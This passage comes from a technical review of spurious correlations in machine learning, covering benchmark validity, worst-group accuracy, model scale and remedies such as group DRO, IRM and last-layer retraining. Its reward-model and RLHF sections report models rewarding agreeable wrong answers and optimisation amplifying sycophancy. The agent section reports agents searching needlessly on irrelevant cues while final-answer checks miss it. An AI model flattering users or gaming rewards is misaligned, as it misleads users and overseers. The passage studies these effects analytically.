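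Choosing the best of many models also inflates its validation score. If 20 models all have a true accuracy of 60% on conflicting examples, and the validation set contains 100 of these, the best model will score about 69% by luck. Its accuracy therefore needs to be measured again on fresh examples.

### Do the standard benchmarks measure this failure?

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 training methods and found that benchmarks often rank methods differently. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. The paper proposes three requirements for a valid benchmark. Models trained by ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark's results should agree most with those of similar benchmarks.

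To judge similarity they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

$$K = \log\frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{ERM model})}$$

The reweighted model gives small groups more weight in training, which penalises use of the spurious feature. K is positive if this makes the worst group's correct labels more probable. It was 2.39 for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. Low worst-group accuracy on NICO++ therefore probably reflects something other than a spurious correlation, which would explain why the two rankings disagree.

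ImageNetBG, a benchmark based on images from Xiao and colleagues, met none of the three requirements. Accuracy under ERM differed so little between its groups that no group was meaningfully worse than the rest. MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, did not meet the third requirement.

The test of agreement is the weakest part of this argument. Each benchmark has only a few others for comparison, and Waterbirds scored high partly because it agreed with Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds that Bell and colleagues made themselves, with urban and rural backgrounds. Computing K also requires group labels, and K becomes less reliable when these are noisy.

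Bell and colleagues suggest that developers calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This gave the best result on five of eight data sets, including one tie, but it never beat the better of two simpler rules by more than about a point. On one data set it was almost 8 points worse.

Even a benchmark that meets all three requirements may be too simple. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023) argues that the usual data sets lack properties of real data, such as wrong labels and several spurious correlations of varying difficulty. Most of these data sets also keep the spurious feature at its training scale, so they can measure the effect of a changed correlation but not a failure threshold.

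## How large is the failure on real data and in recent models?

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Researchers most often measure the failure as the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. The CelebA task is to classify celebrities' hair as blond or not blond. Gender is the spurious feature, because 94% of the pictures labelled blond show women (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*).

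In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained standard networks by ERM on both data sets and five others. The table gives the networks' test accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Data set | Task | Groups differ by | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or waterbird | Background | 84.1% | 69.1% |
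| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 95.0% | 57.6% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 81.0% | 66.4% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Identities mentioned | 85.4% | 63.2% |
| CheXpert | Disease in chest X-rays | Demographics | 88.6% | 41.7% |
| MIMIC-IV | Intensive-care records | Race and gender | 80.0% | 72.1% |
| GRACE | Heart patients' records | Age and sex | 95.1% | 93.3% |

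The Waterbirds average is low because half of the test birds have a conflicting background. If the network correctly classifies 99% of the birds whose background matches, it must get about 69% of the conflicting ones right to average 84.1%. On a test set with the training proportions, where 95% of the backgrounds match, the same network would score about 97.5%.

In the first four rows, the difficult groups are ones where the usual cue is missing or points to the wrong label, such as waterbirds on land or blond men. The cue itself looks the same as in training, so these results measure failure when the correlation is reversed or absent rather than when the feature is stronger.

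The last three rows concern patients who are rare in the data, which is a different problem. Retraining the CheXpert classifier on balanced classes, without group information, raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.6% but lowered average accuracy to 79.3%. Much of that gap therefore comes from label imbalance. The same step raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.6% to 69.6%, so not all of the CelebA gap is due to gender either. Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are chosen. In a second comparison on CivilComments, which took the minimum over every identity group, ERM scored 48.0%.

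Larger gaps appear when there are more groups. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduces SpuCoSun, an image data set with four classes and 16 groups. ERM's average accuracy, with groups weighted by their training proportions, was 96.0%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 29.3%. A second version of the data set replaces the spurious feature with one that varies less and that networks learn sooner. Average accuracy rose to 96.7% and worst-group accuracy fell to 21.9%, as expected if a spurious feature's availability drives ERM's reliance on it.

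### Treatment marks and hospital marks in X-rays

Izmailov and colleagues give an example from CXR-14, a collection of chest X-rays. Most of the images that are positive for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, show a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. A network can score well by detecting the drain, but it then finds the patients who least need a diagnosis, because doctors have already treated them.

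The usual measure for such a task is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one. If a share q of the ill patients have a drain, the overall AUC is exactly

$$\text{AUC} = q\,\text{AUC}_{\text{drain}} + (1-q)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{no drain}}$$

Suppose q is 0.8 and the two AUCs are 0.95 and 0.75. The overall AUC is then 0.91, but it is only 0.75 for patients not yet treated. These patients have no drain, so the network lacks the evidence it relied on, though nothing misleads it. For this reason, Izmailov and colleagues report the lower AUC as the worst-group result.

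Izmailov and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that networks diagnosed chest X-rays partly from metal tokens specific to each hospital. These tokens help predict illness when illness rates differ between hospitals. Suppose two hospitals supply equally many images, and 30% of the patients are ill at the first but only 1% at the second. About 97% of the ill patients and 41% of the healthy ones come from the first hospital. A model that uses only the token has an AUC of 0.78 on the pooled data. At a third hospital, where every image has the same token, its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

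The loss in performance at a new hospital varies widely, as with the Camelyon17 tumour images, but it does not identify the feature responsible because hospitals differ in staining, equipment and patients at once. The chest drain in pneumothorax X-rays is better evidence of a shortcut because testers can compare patients with and without one, although patients with a drain may also have a larger and more visible pneumothorax.

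### Model size and pretraining

A larger network has more capacity both to learn the core feature and to memorise exceptions to the spurious one. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested which effect is stronger. Models trained by plain ERM had poor worst-group error on Waterbirds and CelebA whatever their size. When the training examples were weighted so that every group counted equally, small models did fairly well on the worst group, while larger ones did better on average but worse on the worst group.

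On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit every training example had errors above 60%. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues trained linear classifiers on random combinations of a fixed network's features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 combinations, and models that fitted all the training data had errors of at least 42.4%. A small model has to find a rule that also works for the upweighted exceptions because it cannot memorise them, whereas a large model can rely on the background and memorise the exceptions, much as Puli and colleagues later found.

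A simulation supports this explanation. Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 examples with 100 core and 100 spurious coordinates. The spurious coordinates pointed to the correct label in 90% of examples. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. The largest models did best when noise replaced the spurious signal or when the groups were equally large, so size was harmful only in combination with the correlation. The core coordinates were also so noisy that the best rule using only them would be right 84% of the time, so for plain ERM this would be a noisy-core problem.

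Pretraining changes which features a network has available before it is trained on the task. Izmailov and colleagues used ERM to train an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 68.8%. When they retrained only the last layer on held-out data in which all groups were equally common, worst-group accuracy rose to 91.1%. The network had already learned to recognise the birds, but its original last layer gave the background too much weight.

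With the last layer retrained in this way, worst-group accuracy rose linearly with in-distribution accuracy, and the choice of pretraining had a large effect. The best results, from the more recent ConvNeXt network, were 97% on Waterbirds, 92% on CelebA and 50% on a set of satellite images. These results measure how much information about the core feature a network contains, not how much an ordinary ERM classifier would use it, because the balanced data had already removed the advantage of relying on the background.

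### Vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP can classify images from short descriptions without training on the task, so any spurious correlation they use comes from the captioned web images they learned from. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, 2026) tested 194 such models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters.

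Besides ImageNet and CelebA, they used UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which the model must tell city cars from country cars. The background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can each suggest the wrong answer. The table gives the rank correlation of each of two measures of scale with accuracy across the models.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
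|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training examples | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models tended to do better on the worst group when there was one misleading cue, but not when there were two. UrbanCars reverses the cues rather than strengthening them, although two misleading cues together come closer to a stronger feature because their effects on the score can add up. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues agreed with the car and 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that scaling helps models exploit context, but the second correlation is still positive, so it does not show that larger models do worse when both cues conflict.

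They also compared models of different sizes that shared the same family, data, resolution and patch size. Across 26 such comparisons, the larger model gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet and lost an average of 4.2 points of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. This loss is weak evidence that size does harm, because worst-group accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, and many comparisons share a model. The nine comparisons within the SigLIP and SigLIP2 families average a loss of 14.9 points, while the other 17 average a gain of 1.5. Worst-group accuracy can also change because a larger model responds differently to the descriptions and predicts one class more often. With a broader set of descriptions, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0.19.

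The evidence for cleaner training data is mixed, while the evidence for more data is more consistent. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to curation alone, although the two sets of models also differ in architecture. They also compared models trained on CommonPool-1B with models trained on DataComp-1B, its filtered counterpart. Both sets averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA the models trained on filtered data did far better, at 81.1% against 52.7%.

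Vision-language models that answer open questions about pictures have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 spurious patterns in realistic questions and found that even the strongest of 15 models often relied on them. Training on artificial examples helped the models with new patterns but lowered their overall performance.

### What reward models prefer

Developers often train a language model to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model itself learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′, the usual loss is

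$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}\right)$$

where r is the score. This is the logistic loss from earlier sections, with the difference between two scores as the margin. Training a reward model is therefore a form of ERM, and if people tended to prefer longer or more agreeable answers, the score can come to depend on length or agreement.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured this in five reward models, four recent and one older, based on DeBERTa. Their length test is one of the few that strengthen a feature on purpose. They collected correct answers to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477. The reward model then had to prefer the correct answer to an incorrect one averaging 184 words.

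The older model chose between short correct and incorrect answers at chance level but strongly preferred the correct answer once it was longer. Several of the newer models more often chose the incorrect answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. The test included no lengthened incorrect answers, which would be the conflicting examples for a model that rewards length, so the older model's preference could only help it.

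Agreement with the user had a large effect in all five models. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model got right, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, whereas an ideal model would never prefer it. This test reverses the cue by making it point to the wrong answer, but does not vary its strength.

Two of the models share a training procedure and a model family, so comparing them gives a rough test of the effect of size. The version with 0.6 billion parameters followed wrong suggestions 43% of the time, and the version with 8 billion did so 24% of the time. Size is not the only influence, because two other models, both built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, differed by even more, at 31% and 58%.

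Writing style mattered less. Fein and colleagues calculated how typical each answer was of one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The average strength of the correlation was about 0.1, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. They used existing answers and did not strengthen or reverse the style.

### How optimisation strengthens a feature

A fixed test set contains whatever lengths and opinions its authors put there. Training against a reward model is different because the language model can change its answers to raise the score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard form of this training, which maximises the reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Its ideal solution is

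$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's distribution over answers and β is the strength of the optimisation.

Suppose the reward includes a term $w\ell$, where $\ell$ is the length of the answer, and the rest of the reward does not depend on length. If the original lengths are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the formula implies that the average length rises by $\beta w s^2$, or $\beta w s$ standard deviations, which grows without limit as $\beta$ increases. With enough optimisation, the reward model scores answers much longer than any in its training data, and at those lengths a longer answer may not be better. The language model has then raised the feature scale even though the users and their questions have not changed.

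A milder method, best-of-N, draws N answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest score. Even if the score depended only on length, the best of 64 answers would be about 2.3 standard deviations longer than average. Best-of-N can select unusual answers, but only ones the original model could write.

An answer either agrees with the user or corrects them, so optimisation makes agreement more frequent. If every agreeing answer scores Δ higher than every correcting one, the log-odds of agreement rise by βΔ. For example, with βΔ = 2, a model that agreed with a false belief 20% of the time would do so 65% of the time.

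Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user states a false belief or challenges a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. An average over all prompts could therefore hide this increase on a large minority of them.

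Removing one preference can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against one of the newer reward models, with a penalty for long answers. They used three penalty levels with four runs each. From no penalty to the highest, the results changed as follows:

| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
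| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty shifted optimisation pressure from length to confidence, since reward models tend to penalise hedging and short answers leave less room for it. But factual accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, and shorter answers might be less accurate for other reasons. The experiment did not measure how far the answers lay outside the reward model's training data.

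Lamparth and colleagues also proved that tests on fixed answers cannot, in general, detect this kind of substitution. They constructed four cases that give identical results on the fixed data, even for a tester who knows the true quality of every answer. The same correction removed the bias, moved it to another feature or lowered the quality of the answers, depending on which language model training started from. ERM's in-distribution guarantees have the same limit.

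A length correction published by other researchers reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward across the five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers were pooled across prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models then tended to give shorter answers higher rewards, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than any before the correction. Training and best-of-N compare answers to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation is the wrong one to check.

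Evidence is mixed on whether larger language models are more prone to agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which this tendency rose with model size. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes tests of twelve models in which several forms of agreement increased with capability. Fein and colleagues found the opposite in their pair of reward models. These studies measure different things, since a model can judge answers well and still write agreeable ones if its own training rewarded them.

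### Agents that call tools on irrelevant cues

Language models increasingly work as agents that decide when to search the web or run code. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such decisions can depend on a meaningless cue. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, on 500 factual questions suited to web search and 500 mathematics problems suited to Python. They used reinforcement learning to maximise the average reward for correct final answers. This is not ERM in the strict sense, but it also favours whatever predicts success on the training questions.

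In each run, they added one cue to all the factual questions and to none of the mathematics problems. They then tested the agent on mathematics problems with and without the cue. Adding the cue to mathematics problems reverses its association with the type of task but does not make it stronger. The table gives the share of problems on which the agent searched the web, for harder problems from the same source as the training data and for a separate set of school problems.

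| Cue | Harder problems, without → with cue | School problems, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up web index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| An instruction to mark the final answer with tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

Agents trained without the cues changed their search rate by less than two points, so the effect came from training. With the web index label, the agent searched on 40% of the school problems, but its accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%. An agent can make a useless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly, so checking only final answers would miss the shortcut.

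In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues added cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a code notebook, to the mathematics problems. The agent did not run noticeably more Python on factual questions with the cue. They think this is because a shortcut forms only for a tool that the agent has learned to use well. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. If so, more capable agents would be more vulnerable.

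Two tasks are too few to establish this, because search and Python differ in many other ways. In a further test, adding the programming cues to the factual questions, where the agent did learn, raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. So the meaning of the cue also matters, and the agent seems to link a cue to a tool more easily when the words already suggest that tool.

Yang and colleagues also varied the correlation strength for the instruction about answer tags. Searches on the harder problems rose by 21.7 points when the cue always accompanied factual questions, by 12.1 points at 90% and by 11.7 points at 80%. They did not rise at 70%, and rose by about 1 to 2 points at 60% and 50%. Yang and colleagues suggest a threshold between 70% and 80%. The theory of statistical skew predicts a gradual decline instead, but it covers linear classifiers, not agents. Each setting had only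 one 30-step training run, so the apparent threshold could be chance variation between runs.

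## Which changes to training reduce the failure, and when is plain ERM as good?

If one of the skews, or the drive for large margins, makes a model rely on a spurious feature, removing that cause should reduce the reliance. Nguyen and colleagues interpret existing robust training methods as solutions to the two skews. A method's results are then also evidence about the cause it targets.

### Oversampling and weight decay

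Nagarajan and colleagues propose two remedies for statistical skew, though they tested neither. One is to show the conflicting examples more often during gradient descent, so that they appear as often as the aligned ones. In the four-point data this has the same effect as setting p to 0.5, so gradient descent never puts weight on the background. To do this, the developer must know which training examples are conflicting.

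*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) collects results in which resampling raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 77.7% on Waterbirds and from 62.6% to 87.4% on CelebA. Oversampling would have no effect on a linear model trained to the limit, because duplicating examples leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged. Puli and colleagues note that giving some examples more weight in the loss also leaves it unchanged. Deleting aligned examples does change the max-margin classifier, but having less data increases the risk of overfitting.

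The other remedy is weight decay, a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on large weights, which needs no group labels. Nagarajan and colleagues expect it to speed up convergence to the max-margin classifier exponentially. The four-point data give reason for doubt. With B = 1 and the exponential loss, the penalised optimum has aligned margin a and conflicting margin c that satisfy

$$a\,e^{a} = \frac{2p}{\lambda}, \qquad c\,e^{c} = \frac{2(1-p)}{\lambda}$$

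At p = 0.9, the failure threshold (a + c)/(a − c) is 3.7 for λ = 0.01 and 7.1 for λ = 0.0001. Training without weight decay until t = 1/λ gives thresholds of 3.8 and 7.9. Weight decay therefore does not help here, because a penalty strong enough to make training converge quickly also stops the core weight from growing.

On real data, weight decay may help for a different reason. When Puli and colleagues trained ERM on CelebA, worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points across combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The best model used large values of both, and its loss was about 0.4 on both aligned and conflicting examples. They think large values make training unstable and so keep the margins small. If so, weight decay works by keeping the network away from the max-margin classifier, the opposite of what Nagarajan and colleagues had in mind. The two runs they compare in detail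 differ in both settings, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

### A rescaled margin

For geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues suggest a "balanced" max-margin classifier. Among all weight vectors of length 1, it is the one that maximises

$$\min\Big(\min_{\text{aligned}} y\,w\cdot x,\;\; c\,\min_{\text{conflicting}} y\,w\cdot x\Big)$$

where c is now a constant between 0 and 1. Shrinking the conflicting margins forces the classifier to fit those examples more generously, which makes the shortcut more expensive. This needs the same group labels as oversampling, and again they did not test it.

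They recommend a sufficiently small c, but c can be too small. In the four-point data, which need no correction, setting B = 1 and c = 0.5 gives weights in the ratio 1.5 to −0.5. The classifier then misclassifies a cow on grass as a camel once the grass is more than three times as strong as in training. Choosing c therefore requires validation data with enough examples of both kinds.

### Losses that discourage large margins

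Puli and colleagues change the loss to penalise margins that are too large. A core feature that determines the label can give every example the same margin, but using the background raises some margins and lowers others. They prove that, in their linear data with fewer weights than examples, a classifier has equal margins on all examples only if it uses the core feature alone.

Write ℓ for the logistic loss, u for the margin and σ for the logistic function. Their four losses are

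$$\ell\big(u\,(1-\sigma(u/T))\big), \qquad \begin{cases}\ell(u) & u \le u_0\\ \ell(2u_0-u) & u > u_0\end{cases}, \qquad \ell(u)+\lambda\ln(1+u^2), \qquad \ell(u)+\lambda u^2$$

Each falls until the margin reaches some value and then rises. For the first, that value is about 1.28T. (The paper gives 0.278T, which is the number passed to ℓ at that point.)

None of the losses needs group labels in training, but a developer still has to choose settings such as λ. The table gives worst-group accuracy first when Puli and colleagues chose settings using group labels in the validation data, then when they used only class labels. Just Train Twice, a rival method, trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that the first one got wrong.

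| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8%, 57.5% | 70.8%, 69.1% | 60.1%, 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2%, 53.3% | 71.7%, 71.7% | 69.9%, 53.4% |
| Squared penalty (fourth loss) | 81.4%, 70.3% | 80.5%, 78.7% | 69.9%, 67.8% |

All four losses beat ERM on every data set, with or without validation group labels. But each figure averages only two runs, and the new losses had separate settings for each class. Balancing the classes alone helps on CelebA, so it may account for part of the gain there. The theorem also doesn't cover these networks. They have more weights than training examples, so many solutions give equal margins, including some that use the background.

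### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining keeps the features a network learned by ERM and replaces only the final layer, which weighs them. Izmailov and colleagues fit a logistic regression on each of ten random group-balanced subsets of held-out data and average the weights to get the new layer. Only the held-out examples need group labels.

The large gain on Waterbirds described earlier suggests that ERM had learned the core feature but weighted it badly. This is supported by a comparison with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. Before the last layer was retrained, group DRO scored 90.6% on Waterbirds and ERM scored 68.8%. After retraining, ERM scored 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across six image and text data sets, no robust method beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points after retraining. All of these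 networks had been pretrained on large general collections, so the core features came partly from pretraining.

Retraining the last layer can help even when the held-out examples are a random part of the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the explanation was neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink to their average. They found no sign of it within the usual training time on four data sets. Instead, the benefit depended on the held-out set's group balance. Retraining did no better than ERM when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but did much better when it was more balanced.

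Some methods improve the balance without using group labels. Automatic feature reweighting gives held-out example i a weight proportional to

$$\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the ERM model assigns to the correct label, γ is a setting, and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. Examples that the ERM model finds difficult, many of them conflicting, therefore count for more.

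Hill and colleagues also found that the retrained layer approached the max-margin classifier extremely slowly, and that its smallest margin predicted group accuracy poorly. These results fit the statistical-skew account better than the geometric-skew account, at least for the last layer.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs no labels for the spurious feature. It needs training data divided into environments, such as hospitals, in which the feature's correlation with the label differs. Finding a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every environment is intractable, so the usual version minimises

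$$\sum_e \left[R_e(f) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment e. The penalty vanishes when a slight rescaling of the model's output would not lower the loss in any environment. Suppose a model of the four-point data uses only the background, with weight b and squared loss. Its penalty is zero if $bB = 2p_e - 1$, which means 0.6 where the correlation strength is 0.8, and 0.8 where it is 0.9. No single positive b satisfies both, so the model pays a penalty. If both environments had the same correlation strength, the penalty could not expose the background.

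*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (November 2026) found that IRM beat ERM on all nine planted text shortcuts. It also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession. The task was to predict which of two professions a short biography described. The person's gender matched the profession's stereotype in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none at test time. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. The study trained only a linear layer on a frozen language model, and a network with more capacity may satisfy IRM's penalty without becoming more robust.

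### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group DRO replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group,

$$\min_f \max_g R_g(f)$$

and in practice it keeps raising the weight of whichever groups currently have high losses. It needs a group label for every training example. In the results collected by Park and colleagues, it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 62.6% to 89.0%. On Waterbirds it reached only 78.6%, 12 points below the figure from Izmailov and colleagues, who tuned it and stopped training according to worst-group validation accuracy. The tuning therefore seems to matter about as much as the objective.

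SCER, a method from Park and colleagues, penalises last-layer weights that align with the difference between backgrounds within a class and rewards weights that align with the difference between classes. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST as the correlation in training becomes stronger.

| Correlation strength | ERM | Group DRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30.9% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
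| 0.90 | 7.8% | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| 0.95 | 10.1% | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.5% | 38.7% | 56.0% |

Group DRO does nearly as well as SCER at spurious correlations up to 0.95, and both come close to the 75% accuracy that the digit's shape allows. At 0.99, too few training examples conflict with the spurious correlation for reweighting to work well.

Reweighting can't help a group that has no training examples. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) removed one conflicting group from training and tested on it. Group DRO's accuracy on that group fell from 90.6% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 73.1% to 3.4% on Colored MNIST. Their own method, which uses unlabelled pictures from the missing group, reached 87.3% on Waterbirds and 7.5% on Colored MNIST. All the pictures in such a group have the same label, so a method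 can also raise this score by predicting that label more often.

### Does anything beat well-tuned ERM?

The gains so far come mostly from tests built around a known spurious correlation. Domain generalisation is a broader problem, in which a model trains on several kinds of data, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and must then classify another kind, such as sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods on DomainBed, a suite of such tasks, and found that none consistently beat carefully tuned ERM.

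Newer methods do slightly better than ERM on some of these tasks. For PACS, the task just described, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists average accuracies of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM, and 85.5% and 86.4% for the later methods Fishr and SAGM. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports a method that beat ERM on every real DomainBed data set, but its models were chosen using validation data from the test domain, which a developer would not normally have. The method brought no significant improvement on synthetic data, where the spurious correlation is strongest, so its gains elsewhere may have little to do with spurious features.

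Some gains depend on how much of the network is trained. With the earlier layers frozen, the method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) beat ERM by about 2 to 4 points on three benchmarks. When the whole network was trained and photographs were the unseen domain, it scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ERM and 95.2% for IRM. Combining many models is more dependable. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) describes ensembles and weight averaging as generally better than ERM on these benchmarks, but its versions combine 18 trained models. Neither approach involves identifying a spurious feature.

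The largest recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers models that combine inputs such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM. The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains for three of their tasks.

| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test domain |
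|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |
| Motor faults | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |

"Marginal" is a fair description of the gain over ERM on sentiment, but not on motor faults. However, the best method depends on the task, and the one that did best on kitchen actions did slightly worse than ERM on motor faults. A developer who had to choose a method in advance could therefore expect a smaller gain than the table suggests.

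One reading of these results is that ERM is adequate. It often learns good core features, and Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, conjecture that failures due to spurious correlations may be less pronounced in practice. Their theory concerns training sets with wrong labels. Suppose a share η of the labels is wrong and the spurious feature matches the true label in a share p of n examples. A classifier that relies on the core feature must memorise the wrong labels, about ηn of them. One that relies on the spurious feature must memorise more, by about

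$$n(1-p)(1-2\eta)$$

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.99, the difference is ten examples if all labels are correct and five if a quarter are wrong. Label noise therefore reduces the shortcut's disadvantage, while more data increases it. Several specialised methods resisted the effect of label noise in synthetic experiments, but Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that these methods did better than ERM on real data.

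The other explanation for ERM's good ranking is that the benchmarks rarely contain the harmful shift. A sketch of a dog lacks the colour and texture of a photograph, but it need not contain features associated with horses. On such data, models with higher in-distribution accuracy often have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too ("accuracy on the line"), which leaves methods that remove spurious features little to gain. Nagarajan and colleagues add that ERM's failures still matter even when it ranks well, since the alternatives may not be good enough yet.

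The second reading fits the evidence better. When an experimenter reverses a correlation, IRM and group DRO often beat ERM by tens of points, which would be hard to explain if ERM were adequate in general. But that doesn't make either method a good default for an unknown shift. Lynch and colleagues found a gap without any known spurious correlation, and methods that target spurious correlations may not close that kind of gap.

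### When is the spurious feature worth using?

Ignoring an informative feature can lower in-distribution accuracy. In the nine text experiments of *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, IRM's in-distribution accuracy was 2.2 to 11.7 points below ERM's. Group DRO lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.1% to 91.4%. Some loss is unavoidable when the core feature is noisy, but a model can in principle avoid it if the core feature determines the label.

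Whether ignoring the spurious feature is worth the lost accuracy depends on the shift. In the earlier example with Gaussian noise, the combined rule is 2.7 points more accurate than the core-only rule while the correlation holds, but 9.2 points less accurate where it reverses. The combined rule is therefore better on average if the correlation reverses for fewer than about 22% of examples. Anchor regression has a similar trade-off, controlled by a parameter that sets how large a shift to prepare for.

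*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* also reports a test with actors' names inserted into film reviews. In the training data, Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones.

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No name added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the review | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the review | 57.4% | 67.1% |

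Among reviews with an added name, IRM with the strong penalty is more accurate than ERM only if the name is misleading in more than about 60% of them. A weaker penalty, which reduced reliance on the name a little, gave the best average accuracy over the three kinds of review, 74.5% against 73.9% for ERM. A developer who cares most about reviews with misleading names would still prefer the strong penalty.

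### Tests with a stronger feature

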